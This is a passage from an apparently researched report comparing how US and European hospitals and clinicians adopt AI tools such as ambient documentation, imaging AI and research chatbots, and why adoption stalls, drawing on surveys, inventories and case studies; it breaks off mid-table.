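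The gap is large and remains after allowing for hospitals' margins, size and system membership, which suggests that part of it comes from the vendor. But the survey compares hospitals at one moment, and those that chose Epic may have been richer or keener on technology in ways that the researchers couldn't measure, so the survey doesn't show that a hospital could close the gap by switching to Epic.

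Rural location has almost no effect of its own in this analysis, although only 56% of rural hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, against 81% of urban ones. Rural patients do miss out, but probably because their hospitals are more often small, independent and short of money. Grants given to hospitals for being rural would therefore do less than help with whatever each hospital lacks.

Epic's customer records provide a check on these self-reports. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, used them to identify hospitals that had an ambient documentation tool or were installing one in June 2025. They counted 1,744 such hospitals among the 2,784 that use Epic, or 62.6%. That is below the 73% the AHA survey gives for all hospitals, even though adoption ought to be above average at Epic hospitals.

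The figures may differ because Yang and Graetz counted only products in Epic's marketplace for outside applications, and because the AHA kept collecting answers until October. The hospitals that answered the AHA may also have been unusually keen on AI. But the lower figure can overstate adoption too, because it counts every hospital in a health system once the system has begun to install a tool. A sensible estimate for mid-2025 is about two-thirds of Epic hospitals and a smaller share of other hospitals.

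Adoption also varied with finances and ownership in these records. After adjustment for other characteristics, 67.6% of hospitals in the quarter with the best operating margins had an ambient tool, against 58.0% in the quarter with the worst. Adoption was 70.2% at non-profit hospitals, 45.0% at government hospitals and 28.8% at for-profit ones. It was 73.1% at hospitals with the most patients per member of staff and 61.7% at those with the fewest, which fits the idea that hospitals buy these tools to relieve overworked doctors. Yang and Graetz also found a gap of about ten percentage points between metropolitan and other hospitals. They did not adjust for system membership, which may be why adoption varied with location in their analysis but not in the AHA data.

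For-profit hospitals took up generative AI quickly. In the 2024 AHA survey, only 6.5% of them had it in the EHR, but 51.4% planned to have it within a year. By 2025, after adjusting for other differences, they were about as likely as government hospitals to use generative AI, though for-profit hospitals that used AI had about four fewer uses each. ONC attributes large swings in its own figures partly to whole systems adopting a tool together. One decision at a chain's headquarters can change the survey answers of dozens of hospitals, so a jump like this may not reflect a separate decision by each hospital.

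Richwine and colleagues suggest that generative AI may be narrowing the divide. Their main example is critical access hospitals, a federal category for very small, mostly remote hospitals. These lag by 8.2 points on predictive AI but by only 3.1 on generative AI, and the 3.1-point gap could be chance. Some narrowing is plausible because a note-writing tool needs less of the tidy, coded data that a sepsis model depends on. But the two estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error, and the researchers report that the patterns for the two kinds of AI generally did not differ significantly. Epic hospitals are ahead by practically the same amount on both.

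Hospitals that are slower to adopt AI also tend to test it less. Among hospitals with predictive AI in 2024, 76% of those in health systems had tested most or all of their models for accuracy on their own patients' data. The share was 41% among independent hospitals, slightly lower than the year before. Such testing takes data and staff, and many small hospitals have little of either to spare.

A few of the slower hospitals may have been careful. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals already using generative AI in 2024 with those planning to start within a year. Hospitals that tested most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias, and monitored them after launch, were 12 percentage points less likely to be already using generative AI than hospitals that did only one of these three things. Some hospitals that look slow in a survey may be managing well by waiting a year for better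 evidence.

### What doctors say they use

Surveys of doctors show lower use of documentation tools than surveys of hospitals do, and they also reveal a kind of AI that the hospital surveys miss. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 doctors in January and February 2026 and reports that 81% use AI professionally. That figure includes the 9% of respondents who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who had at least one use of AI in their own practice was 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

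| Use in the doctor's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

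Ambient documentation is in 73% of hospitals, but only 28% of doctors use AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a hospital counts as a user if any of its doctors have the tool, and only 24% of the doctors surveyed gave a hospital as their practice setting. Some doctors who use an ambient tool may have ticked "progress notes" in the line above. Even so, the difference suggests that many hospitals with ambient documentation had given it to only a minority of their doctors by early 2026.

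The largest change was in using AI to summarise research. Three times as many doctors did this in 2026 as in 2024, and it became the most common use. The AHA's list of 16 uses does not include it, unless a respondent counts it as clinical decision support. A doctor can ask such a service a question on a phone, without waiting for the hospital to buy or connect software.

Usage logs, which do not rely on memory, confirm the growth. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research published in October 2026 on OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions with AI. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that time, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants sent it 270 million queries. Slightly more than half concerned clinical decisions, mostly about treatment, and clinicians often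 asked about conditions outside their own specialty. The monthly counts include occasional as well as daily users, and the logs do not show whether the answers changed anyone's care.

Later surveys point the same way, though they come from Doximity, an online network for doctors that has a commercial interest in their using AI. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reports that more than 65% of doctors used AI daily or weekly. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November more than half said they used it every day, and describes a shift in use from administrative work towards clinical questions.

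OpenEvidence spread across the United States in less time than Vestre Viken took to get from BoneView's CE mark to routine use. BoneView was harder to introduce because it had to work inside a hospital's systems and helps decide which patients go home. But the spread of OpenEvidence shows that American doctors took up AI very quickly when they could start using it on their own. Doctors' reluctance to use new tools therefore probably doesn't explain most of the lag, at least for tools that save them time or answer their own questions.

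## What surveys and inventories in Europe show

Imaging AI still ranks first in most European counts of AI projects and hospital tools. But in one survey of individual clinicians, chatbots tied with imaging, and in another, writing tools were far ahead of it. Most of the European figures date from 2024 or early 2025, when imaging also led ambient documentation among the tools that large American health systems had deployed. Europe may therefore differ less from the United States than a comparison with the latest American surveys suggests.

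### Sweden

Twenty-one regions run Sweden's public health care. In March 2019 the government asked the National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen) to find out how much AI the regions used and for what. *Digitala vårdtjänster och artificiell intelligens i hälso- och sjukvården* (Socialstyrelsen, 2019) describes a great deal of research but few tools in regular use. Most of these tools helped with diagnosis or clinical decisions, in fields such as radiology (especially mammography), pathology, dermatology and eye medicine. Others, such as sensors to prevent falls and medicine boxes that reminded people to take their tablets, monitored patients at home. Administration was not among the main uses.

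AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, asked Sweden's 21 regions to report their AI projects between June and December 2024, and 17 did. AI Sweden's *New report* (2025) counts 179 projects. Diagnostics and prediction made up 41% of them, and management and planning came second with 30%. The management group includes software that helps to write records, mask sensitive data or plan schedules. The diagnostic group includes predictive AI as well as imaging, so imaging's own share must have been somewhat below 41%. Primary care, psychiatry and prevention had few projects.

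Only 24 of the 179 projects (13%) were in routine use. The percentage depends partly on how readily regions list early ideas, because a region that reports every small experiment will have a lower percentage than one that reports only its mature tools, even if both have the same number in use. The count is easier to interpret, and works out to an average of 1.4 tools in use per region across the 17 regions.

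AI Sweden also describes "significant inequality" between regions. Västra Götaland, Halland, Skåne, Östergötland and Stockholm reported 62% of the projects, or about 22 each. Another 12 regions averaged fewer than six, and the remaining four reported nothing. But the first five have about 61% of Sweden's population, so they reported about as many projects per person as the rest of the country.

Halland is the exception, since it has only about 3% of the population. Markus Lingman, a cardiologist and strategist there, credits the skills, data and management support the region built up over a long period. Halland began with imaging and now also uses AI to analyse how patients move through its services.

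Projects per person is also an imperfect measure of fairness. Patients can benefit from a tool only if their local health service has it, so someone in a small region with three projects has fewer chances to benefit than someone in Stockholm, which has 20. AI Sweden would have to compare the tools in routine use in each region to find out whether patients are missing out. Few tools were in routine use in 2024, so patients almost everywhere had little access to AI.

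By spring 2026 the list had grown to around 200 projects, according to Lund (2026) in *The AI frenzy in healthcare*. She writes that AI in Swedish health care now largely means administrative support, such as help with scheduling and record-keeping, while image-heavy fields such as radiology and pathology dominate the uses that involve patients directly. That suggests a shift since 2024, when diagnostics was the larger group, but Lund gives no percentages, so it isn't clear whether administration has overtaken diagnostics.

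Administrative tools have probably multiplied partly because the rules for them are simpler. Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm took only a few months to develop and introduce a program that estimates how long operations will last. Magnus Boman of the Karolinska Institutet told Lund that tools that advise on patients take many years to get from a successful pilot to everyday use. But the boundary between the two groups is uncertain. Some suppliers of note-writing software say their product is not a medical device, and the Swedish Medical Products Agency has started inspections to check whether suppliers classify these products correctly.

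A list of projects also doesn't show how large each one is. The company Tandem Health has sold its note-writing tool to all of primary care in Gävleborg. At Capio St. Göran's Hospital, AI has replaced one of the two radiologists who used to read each screening mammogram. Each of these projects could be a single entry on the list, just like a trial on one ward.

AI Sweden and its partners have replaced the Swedish list with a Nordic one. *The AI healthcare map* reports more than 800 AI projects in publicly funded health care in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Iceland, based on data collected in spring 2026. According to AI Sweden, about a third are in routine operation; the rest are concepts or pilots.

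The 13% and 33% figures are not directly comparable because the second covers four more countries. Suppose Sweden supplied 200 of the 800 projects and still had only 13% in routine use. The total would reach a third if the other four countries had 40% of theirs in routine use, which is quite possible. The figures therefore don't show how much progress Sweden has made since 2024.

### The Netherlands

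Each spring from 2020 to 2022, before generative AI became common, Dutch researchers asked contact people in radiology departments, usually radiologists, which commercial AI products their departments used with patients. The number of departments using at least one product rose from 14 to 23, and the number of installations rose from 19 to 68. Most of the products analysed CT scans of the chest or brain, or X-rays of bones.

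In 2022, 33 of the 69 hospital organisations in the Netherlands replied, and 23 of those had AI in their radiology departments. That is 70% of those that replied, which is too high an estimate for the whole country because departments without AI had tended to stop answering after the first year. If every department that didn't reply had no AI, the share was a third. The true share was probably in between, so reporting only one of these percentages could make Dutch radiology look slow or fast to adopt AI.

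The researchers also asked about tools that departments had given up, which a count of purchases would not show. In 2022, six departments dropped a total of seven products, for reasons including tight budgets and disappointing results.

The consultancy M&I/Partners runs a broader survey called the AI Monitor Hospitals. According to the trade magazine Computable, the 2023 edition had 53 respondents from 42 hospitals, including chief information officers and IT managers, and radiology's lead over other specialties had grown. The 2024 edition had 47 respondents from 43 hospitals. Computable reports that the share of hospitals not using AI fell from 33% to 7% between the two editions, and that 57% were using generative AI such as ChatGPT.

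ICT&health's *AI readiness Dutch hospitals still in infancy, but focus grows* (2025) reports the latest results, from April 2025, with generative AI at 75% of Dutch hospitals and "traditional" AI at 83%. It gives 68% for diagnostic AI in radiology, but Skipr, a Dutch health-care news site, reports that 68% is for diagnostics as a whole and the figure for radiology is 62%. The figures are 48% for administration, 40% for logistics and 35% for communication.

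More Dutch hospitals therefore use generative AI than use AI in radiology. Yet many more use AI in radiology than in administration, even though they use generative AI mainly to transcribe, summarise and format text. This may be because some hospitals classify note-writing as clinical work, while others may count staff use of ChatGPT as generative AI without listing a particular application. Unlike the American Hospital Association's survey, this one doesn't compare ambient documentation with imaging directly, so it can't show which is more common.

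The differences also amount to only a few hospitals. ICT&health does not report how many hospitals took part in 2025, but if it was about 43 again, the 13-percentage-point gap between generative AI and radiology is five or six hospitals.

Half the hospitals used AI to a limited extent, a third to a medium extent, and only one hospital on a large scale. The average hospital had five applications running and had found two of them valuable. According to Skipr, the hospitals judged this from their own experience, not necessarily from a trial. Some of the other three may have been too new to judge. The average hospital was also piloting four applications and developing three more.

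Dutch doctors appear to have moved further towards using AI for text since then. RIVM, the national public health institute, has measured the use of digital care every year since 2021. Its latest results, in the *2025 Digital Healthcare Monitor* (2026), show that doctors used AI more often in 2025 than in 2024, including to look up medical information and to dictate reports.

### Europe as a whole

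The widest survey comes from the World Health Organization's European office, WHO/Europe, whose region extends to Israel, Turkey and central Asia. Fifty of the region's 53 member states answered between June 2024 and March 2025. According to WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025), 64% were already using AI to assist diagnosis, especially in imaging, and 50% had chatbots for patients.

These percentages include countries where use was only experimental or informal. In a presentation of the results, Novillo Ortiz, in *Leveraging artificial intelligence for better health in Europe*, separates the three levels:

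| Use of AI | Countries where established | Pilot | Informal | Any use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting diagnosis | 15 | 14 | 3 | 32 |
| Chatbots for patients | 12 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Logistics, clerical and administrative tasks | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| Symptom checkers and support for treatment decisions | 7 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| Predicting patients' outcomes | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| Surgery and medical robots | 5 | 9 | 3 | 17 |
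| Monitoring patients remotely | 3 | 10 | 3 | 16 |

Only 15 of the 50 countries (30%) described AI for diagnosis as established. Seven more countries reported using AI for diagnosis than patient chatbots, but the difference falls to three when pilots and informal use are excluded.

AI use was more common in the European Union. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, from the United Nations' information centre for western Europe, reports that 74% of the 27 member countries (20) use AI diagnostics and 63% (17) use patient chatbots. That leaves 12 and 8 of the 23 countries outside the EU. The full EU report, WHO/Europe's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2026), appeared later but draws on the same survey answers, so it doesn't show growth since the first report.

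Countries are a very large unit for measuring adoption, because one hospital's pilot can be enough for a country to count as a user, and Malta counts as much as Germany. Each government nominated a coordinator, who gathered answers to 60 questions from national experts. Adib, Letchford and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region*, acknowledge that the survey's terms were loosely defined and that countries interpreted them differently.

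Sweden and the United Kingdom show how much this matters. Digital Watch's *AI-assisted diagnostics expand across Europe*, which summarises the WHO survey results by country, places Sweden among the leaders in AI diagnostics. Yet in the second half of 2024, while the survey was open, Swedish regions told AI Sweden that only 13% of their projects were in routine use. Both can be true, because a country can have a few well-established tools and many pilots. The same summary places the United Kingdom among countries where a limited number of facilities use AI informally, which is an odd description given that NHS England's chest-imaging programme already existed.

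The low figure for administration is also doubtful. Only 20 of the 50 countries reported any AI for logistics, clerical or administrative tasks, and only seven called it established. But the OECD mentions a survey of its members, including 12 EU countries, in which every country that responded was using AI to reduce administrative work. The OECD's members are richer on average, and its question was about a purpose rather than a type of tool. Health ministries may also know less about software that a clinic buys to write its notes than about a national screening programme.

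The OECD's chapter on AI in EU health care contains no count of its own. It is based on a review of published research and interviews with companies and business associations. It recommends a public EU register of approved AI products, modelled on the FDA's list, which would let researchers compare imaging with other fields across Europe, as they already do for American devices.

### What clinicians report

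Imaging has a much smaller lead, or none, in surveys of individual clinicians. In *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, Cofini, Muselli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 587 Italian doctors between September 2024 and March 2025. Only 21.6% had ever used AI in clinical practice. In the past year, 7.7% (45 doctors) had used it for diagnostic imaging and 7.2% (42 doctors) had used a diagnostic chatbot.

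These percentages are a poor guide to Italian doctors in general. The researchers recruited through social media, conferences and word of mouth, which tends to attract people interested in the subject. Only 12.6% of respondents worked in the north, where nearly half of Italians live. The largest specialty was preventive medicine, whose doctors have little reason to use imaging AI. The list of tools also had no entry for writing notes, so the survey could not have found that documentation was the most common use.

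*Artificial Intelligence Use Among Health Care Professionals* (Sezgin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 524 people in the United Kingdom and the United States between January and March 2026. Slightly more than half were nurses, about a fifth were doctors, and the rest had other jobs, such as pharmacist or social worker. About three-quarters had used AI at work in the previous 30 days.

| Use in the past 30 days | UK respondents | US respondents | Doctors in both countries |
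|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 33.6% | 39.5% | 45.0% |
| Finding or summarising research | 29.5% | 30.9% | 42.3% |
| Clinical decision support | 20.1% | 28.9% | 44.1% |
| Data analysis or quality improvement | 14.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Drafting messages to patients | 12.7% | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| Translation | 12.7% | 4.7% | 8.1% |
| Imaging or diagnostics | 6.0% | 10.5% | 14.4% |

In Britain, more than five times as many respondents used AI for documentation as for imaging or diagnostics. The difference in documentation use between the two countries is small enough that it could be due to chance, and 24% of respondents in each country used no AI. British staff do not appear to have held back from using text tools.

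The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Clinicians who sign up for online surveys are probably more comfortable with new software than their colleagues, so the true level of use may be lower. This bias affects the ranking less, because even clinicians who are keen on technology have no use for imaging AI if they don't read scans.

Many respondents used tools that their employers had not supplied. About 40% used a personal tool or account for work, 26% used a separate tool approved by their employer, and 24% used one built into the hospital's systems. Among doctors, 60% used a personal tool or account. Hospital surveys probably miss much of this personal use, in both Britain and the United States.

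Data analysis or quality improvement is the category closest to text monitoring in any of these surveys. Sixteen percent of all respondents reported it, twice as many as reported imaging. But the category would include a nurse who asked a chatbot to make a chart from a spreadsheet, and it doesn't show how many people, if any, were using AI to look for patterns in incident reports or complaints.

### Four ways to count the same hospital

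The surveys produce different results largely because they count different things. For example, in an imaginary European hospital with 1,000 clinicians, 20 use a fracture detector that checks every X-ray, 30 are trying out a note-writing tool, and 300 ask a chatbot work questions on their own phones.

| Type of survey | How the hospital would appear |
|---|---|
| Project list, as used by AI Sweden | One imaging project in routine use and one writing project in pilot |
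| Hospital questionnaire, as reported by ICT&health | A user of both imaging AI and generative AI |
| Questionnaire to governments, as described by Adib and colleagues | Part of the grounds for a national answer on AI diagnostics |
| Survey of clinicians, as run by Sezgin and colleagues | 2% of staff use imaging AI, 3% the note-writing tool and 30% a chatbot |

Imaging is the only tool in routine use on the project list but the least common one in the survey of clinicians, and both results are accurate. The project list better shows what the hospital has managed to introduce, if it records each project's stage, while the survey better shows what staff have adopted on their own.

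None of the four shows how many patients AI affects. Radiology staff are a small part of any workforce, but the 20 people with the fracture detector may together affect the care of everyone who comes in with a suspected broken bone, while the 300 with a chatbot may be using it once a month.

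## Why adoption is slow: interviews, case studies and barrier surveys

Hospitals that have decided to use an AI tool lose much of their time to contracts, IT connections and local approvals, and they often lack the staff to do this work. Opposition from doctors seems to be a smaller problem. Most of the detailed evidence concerns imaging AI, because that is what hospitals were introducing when researchers interviewed their staff. In surveys, American executives mostly blame immature tools and Nigerian health workers mostly blame a lack of training, but these results are hard to compare because the two groups chose from different lists of answers.

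### Where the time went in England

NHS England's chest-imaging programme is the best-documented case. Ramsay and colleagues, led from University College London, followed 10 of the 12 regional networks between March and September 2024. They did 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

Networks were meant to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December, but the first sites didn't start until May 2024. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 hospital trusts were using the tools. By June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, 43 were.

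The three networks studied most closely signed their contracts four, six and ten months late. They then took about six, two and four months to get a first trust running, although the plan had allowed one month. So about two-thirds of their combined delay came before they signed.

Each network had to assemble a selection panel, partly during the winter, when hospitals are under the most pressure. The panels received between four and nine bids each. Some members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and some complained of too much technical paperwork. The bids also included little detail about how a tool would connect to local systems. The networks chose only two of the sixteen suppliers that competed. Every network had to answer queries from losing bidders, which ranged from requests for feedback to legal challenges.

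After contracts were signed, IT teams often had to connect the same tool separately at each trust, because trusts had different radiology systems. One network had already standardised its systems and could do much of the work once. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a common image archive, which delayed this tool but should make later ones easier to add.

Approvals caused similar repetition. Many trusts would not or could not process safety and data-protection forms that didn't follow their own templates, and some approval committees met infrequently. One trust sped up the process by having its clinical safety officer join a project meeting and go through the hazard documents there.

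These results may understate the difficulties, because one of the two networks that did not take part in the study was having extensive problems with the programme. The trusts also had national funding and weekly meetings where networks could share solutions, neither of which a hospital buying a tool on its own would have.

### Connecting the software

For *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people in a Swedish radiology department of 40 between September 2023 and May 2024. The department used software that flags abnormalities such as blood clots in the lungs. One radiologist said that IT departments often stop AI projects and can take a year to give a final answer.

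As at Vestre Viken, the hospital sent anonymised images elsewhere for analysis, and an IT department has to approve and maintain every connection in such a setup. The software also froze or logged people out quite often. The staff were still positive about it and believed it helped them find things they would have missed.

### Immature tools and weak evidence

"Immature" can mean that a tool is inaccurate, awkward to use or untested outside the supplier's own data. Strohm, Hehakaya and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications in radiology*, show how these faults slow adoption in hospitals. Between February and June 2019, they interviewed 20 people who worked in seven Dutch hospitals and four outside informants. They focused on departments that used BoneXpert, which estimates the maturity of a child's bones from a hand X-ray.

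Ten of the 24 interviewees described the performance of AI applications as inconsistent, and nine mentioned the lack of evidence. BoneXpert had been tested in published studies, but interviewees objected that the tests were done in laboratory conditions rather than ordinary clinics. A hospital without evidence from ordinary clinics can trust the supplier's claims, run its own test or wait.

Radiologists had some reason to be wary, because an earlier generation of software, called computer-aided detection, had produced many false alarms and never came into widespread use. Predictive AI has a similar history. Poon and colleagues note that several recent studies have questioned the accuracy of sepsis models, some of which had been available for more than five years.

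Hospitals also have a reason to wait because the tools are changing quickly. Rohit Chandra, chief digital officer of the Cleveland Clinic, called today's technology "probably the most immature version that we're going to see", as Kayser (2026) reports in *AI Chief*. On the same panel, Philip Payne of BJC HealthCare warned against treating medical AI as new, because decades of research already offer lessons on using it. These views are compatible, since a hospital can know how to test current products even if it expects better ones next year.

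Early buyers can end up paying for tools that soon become unnecessary. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes American health systems dropping tools that patients ignored or that the EHR vendor Epic had made redundant. Examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall-prevention cameras at Renown. Suppliers can also go bankrupt, which forced one English trust to stop using its chest-imaging tool.

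### Cost, and whose budget pays

Fourteen of the 24 Dutch interviewees mentioned uncertain funding, more than mentioned inconsistent performance. The two problems are connected, because a department needs evidence of benefit to get funding for a tool but can't collect evidence from its own patients until it has the tool.

The savings may also go to someone other than the buyer. A radiology department might pay for a fracture detector that mainly shortens waits in the emergency department. It would then have to persuade the emergency department to share the cost, but eight of the Dutch interviewees described communication between departments as limited.

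The purchase price is only part of the expense. One of the Swedish radiology staff spoke of "millions" for licences and hardware, presumably in kronor. But in England, the health economist Kevin Herbert judged implementation costs "quite modest" for a radiology department, though there were notable gaps in the records. He was speaking in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators about the whole study. Trusts often took clinicians or IT staff away from their normal work to manage the project, or added it to their existing duties. Some of these people had never run such a project, which delayed the launch in some trusts.

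Pilots are easier to fund than routine use. *Explaining the Slow Adoption of AI Innovations in Health Care* (Apell, Locher and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experts at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg and the organisations around it. Some said funds for AI projects were easy to get, but hospital managers found it hard to justify large, uncertain investments when they had urgent problems to deal with. American organisations may have a similar problem with newer tools. *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Aashima Gupta of Google Cloud, which sells computing services to hospitals, sees unpredictable costs and technical complexity as threats to expanding these organisations' pilots.

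### Regulation and legal liability

"Regulation" covers several bodies of law that delay hospitals in different ways. Medical device rules determine which products hospitals may buy, and they do not seem to have left Sahlgrenska with too few options. Apell and colleagues identified 343 CE-marked AI products, including 182 for radiology, from 284 companies. The hospital also had 58 AI projects of its own, but very few AI tools were in routine clinical use there.

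The study appeared in 2026, but its publication counts stop in 2021 and one interviewee describes working during the pandemic. It also excluded administrative software. Its evidence is therefore about the years before generative AI spread, and mostly about tools for diagnosis and treatment.

Procurement law was a more direct obstacle. One interviewee explained that a Swedish hospital has to specify its requirements before suppliers make offers, which is difficult when nobody at the hospital has used such a tool. Vestre Viken's unusual tender avoided this problem.

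Privacy law restricts which data a tool can use. Petersson, Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare*, interviewed 26 politicians, managers and strategists in one southern Swedish region between October 2020 and May 2021. They said the law made it hard to combine a patient's regional and municipal records. They were also unsure when data stop being personal, since a computer may be able to identify someone even after their name and identity number are removed. Privacy law is less of an obstacle for a fracture detector, which needs only one X-ray, than for text monitoring that uses records from several organisations.

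The leaders also worried about liability. In one example, an online service advises a patient to stay at home when they should have gone to the emergency department. The fault might lie with the developer or with the region that runs the service, and the leaders did not think existing law settled which. They added that clinicians who make a wrong decision on the advice of an AI system could be reported or lose their licence.

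A doctor who will be blamed for mistakes has good reason to check every result, and checking uses time the tool was supposed to save. The English rule that staff finish their own assessment first keeps responsibility with the human reader, but it also means the AI can save time only in other ways, such as moving urgent scans up the queue. Some senior clinicians still asked who would be accountable for a missed condition, and their training did not cover this.

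It is hard to tell how often fear of blame stops a purchase. The Swedish leaders were discussing AI in general, including systems they did not yet have. Of the 24 Dutch interviewees, most of whom knew a real product, only five raised legal responsibility for mistakes.

### Daily work and trust

Radiologists want a tool to appear in the software they already use, with as few extra clicks as possible. BoneXpert worked this way, and ten of the Dutch interviewees mentioned how smoothly it fitted into the image archive.

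Good integration did not guarantee that doctors used the result. In three of the seven hospitals, the doctors who had requested the X-rays did not trust BoneXpert, although it had been on sale for ten years, and repeated the bone-age assessment by hand for every scan. Because another department kept doing the task that radiology had automated, these hospitals may have saved nothing overall.

Involving those doctors earlier might have helped. In the American Medical Association's survey, 85% of doctors wanted to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice or to be responsible for it. Ten of the Dutch interviewees mentioned the value of a "local champion", a radiologist with a strong interest in AI who shares articles with colleagues and arranges for them to try the software.

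Fear of losing their jobs does not appear to have held radiologists back, since none of the Dutch interviewees expressed it. Staff in the later Swedish and English studies generally liked their tools, and Angus Ramsay, who led the English evaluation, said this surprised him most. These studies probably make staff look somewhat keener than they are. Nilsen and colleagues interviewed people who worked directly with the software, and Apell and colleagues deliberately chose people who were interested in AI and knew about it. Sceptics who had stopped using the software would have been less likely to take part.

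### Too few people to test and monitor

Hospitals' capacity for AI governance may be the most neglected barrier, because a hospital can start using a tool without it. In England, seven networks had trouble quickly producing the pre-launch figures that NHS England required. The data were in separate systems that many trusts could not link automatically, so staff had to link them by hand. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) had baseline figures from only eight of 11 networks.

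Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, another of the evaluators, told the Nuffield Trust that he was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the effects of AI. Their ability to do so had apparently played no part in deciding which sites to fund.

Some gaps were very basic. One site wanted only trained staff to use the tool, but its diagnostics system did not control access for each person, so it decided to keep a formal training log. Staff recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where the system has more users and they change more often.

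*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 published frameworks. Eighteen call for validation or evaluation of AI tools, and 16 call for maintenance and monitoring. But 17 of the 19 scored three or less out of seven for implementability, which covers feasibility, resources and likely obstacles. A small hospital can easily find advice to monitor its AI, but will struggle to find guidance on how many staff it needs to do so. The scores are based on what the frameworks contain, not on how hospitals fared when using them.

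American IT leaders have a related worry, that AI is outpacing governance, security and staff readiness (Dyrda, 2026, *The most dangerous trends in health IT*). If they are right, some hospitals are adopting AI faster than they can handle, even if they look slow from outside.

Apell and colleagues argue that the barriers reinforce one another. Without a place to test products, the hospital cannot show that a tool is safe and effective. Clinicians and managers then have less reason to trust it, so they give it less money and time, and it never gets the routine use that would supply the missing evidence. Sahlgrenska had bought proven AI software for MRI scans, but staff lacked the time to introduce it fully.

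The paper's method for deciding which barriers matter most is weaker. The researchers listed strengths and weaknesses under seven headings and rated each heading largely by comparing how many of each it had. They also took a rise in newspaper articles about medical AI as a sign of social acceptance, though many of the articles could have been critical. The chain of causes is plausible, but the ratings do not measure how strongly each cause affects the next.

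### Why the rankings disagree

| Respondents | What they could answer | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| 43 American health systems (Poon and colleagues) | The two biggest of six barriers | Immature tools 77%, finance 47%, regulatory uncertainty 40%, low use by clinicians 17%, lack of expertise or technology 14%, weak support from leaders 7% |
| 1,692 American doctors (American Medical Association) | How important various aids to adoption would be | Proof of safety and efficacy 88%, assurances on data privacy 86% |
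| 24 Dutch interviewees (Strohm and colleagues) | Anything, in conversation | Uncertain funding 14 people, radiologists' varying trust 14, inconsistent performance 10 |

A Nigerian survey produced a very different list. Between December 2025 and March 2026, *Prepared or Unprepared?* (Rabiu, Zubair and colleagues, 2026) asked 761 health workers about ten barriers. Lack of training came first (84.7%), followed by poor infrastructure, such as power and equipment (71.1%). Respondents also cited cost (61.0%), fear of losing jobs (60.6%), ethical concerns (52.9%) and data privacy (52.7%). Staff resistance to change came last (38.0%).

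The American executives and the Nigerian health workers could hardly have agreed, because their lists of barriers had little in common. The Nigerian list omitted immature tools and weak evidence, and the American list omitted training and electricity, though respondents may have counted these last two under expertise or technology.

The number of answers allowed also affects the percentages. Each American health system could choose only two barriers, so the six shares add up to about 200%, and the 77% that chose immature tools had only one choice left for the other five barriers. Only 17% ranked low use by clinicians among their two worst problems, but many more may have had some trouble with it. The Nigerian respondents named 5.6 barriers each on average, which makes nearly every barrier look large.

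Respondents' jobs also tend to influence which barriers they report. Half of the people who answered for the American health systems were chief medical information officers or held similar posts, and most of the others whose titles are known ran IT, data or AI departments. The two lowest-ranked of the six options were lack of in-house expertise and weak support from leaders, which would have reflected badly on the respondents or their superiors. Immature tools, by contrast, would reflect badly on suppliers. The executives may still be right, but an outsider might have ranked the hospitals' own shortcomings higher, as the English evaluators did.

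In the same Nigerian survey, 63.0% said they felt adequately prepared to use AI. At least 48% must therefore have felt prepared while also naming lack of training as a barrier, so many were probably thinking of their colleagues or of the country as a whole. The researchers recruited partly through social media and personal contacts, and they acknowledge that people who already knew about AI were probably overrepresented. The true need for training could therefore be even greater.

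The countries differ in infrastructure, and the difference is not an artifact of the questionnaire. Vestre Viken's fracture detector depends on a server in Belgium, and 45.6% of the Nigerian respondents named unreliable internet as a barrier. A hospital with frequent power cuts would need on-site software and backup power before the tool's quality mattered much.

The American doctors answered a different kind of question, about what would help. Almost anyone will call proof of safety important if asked, but that doesn't mean they would refuse to use AI without it. Most of these doctors already used AI in their practice. Their answers still fit the executives' main complaint about immature tools, since a tool without proof that it works is immature in one sense. The regulations the doctors most wanted were clear rules on liability for errors and monitoring of products after they go on sale.

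### What ambient documentation avoided

None of these researchers asked the same people to rank the barriers to imaging AI and ambient documentation separately, so the comparison has to be inferred from how the two kinds of tool work and how they spread.

| Barrier | Imaging AI | Ambient documentation |
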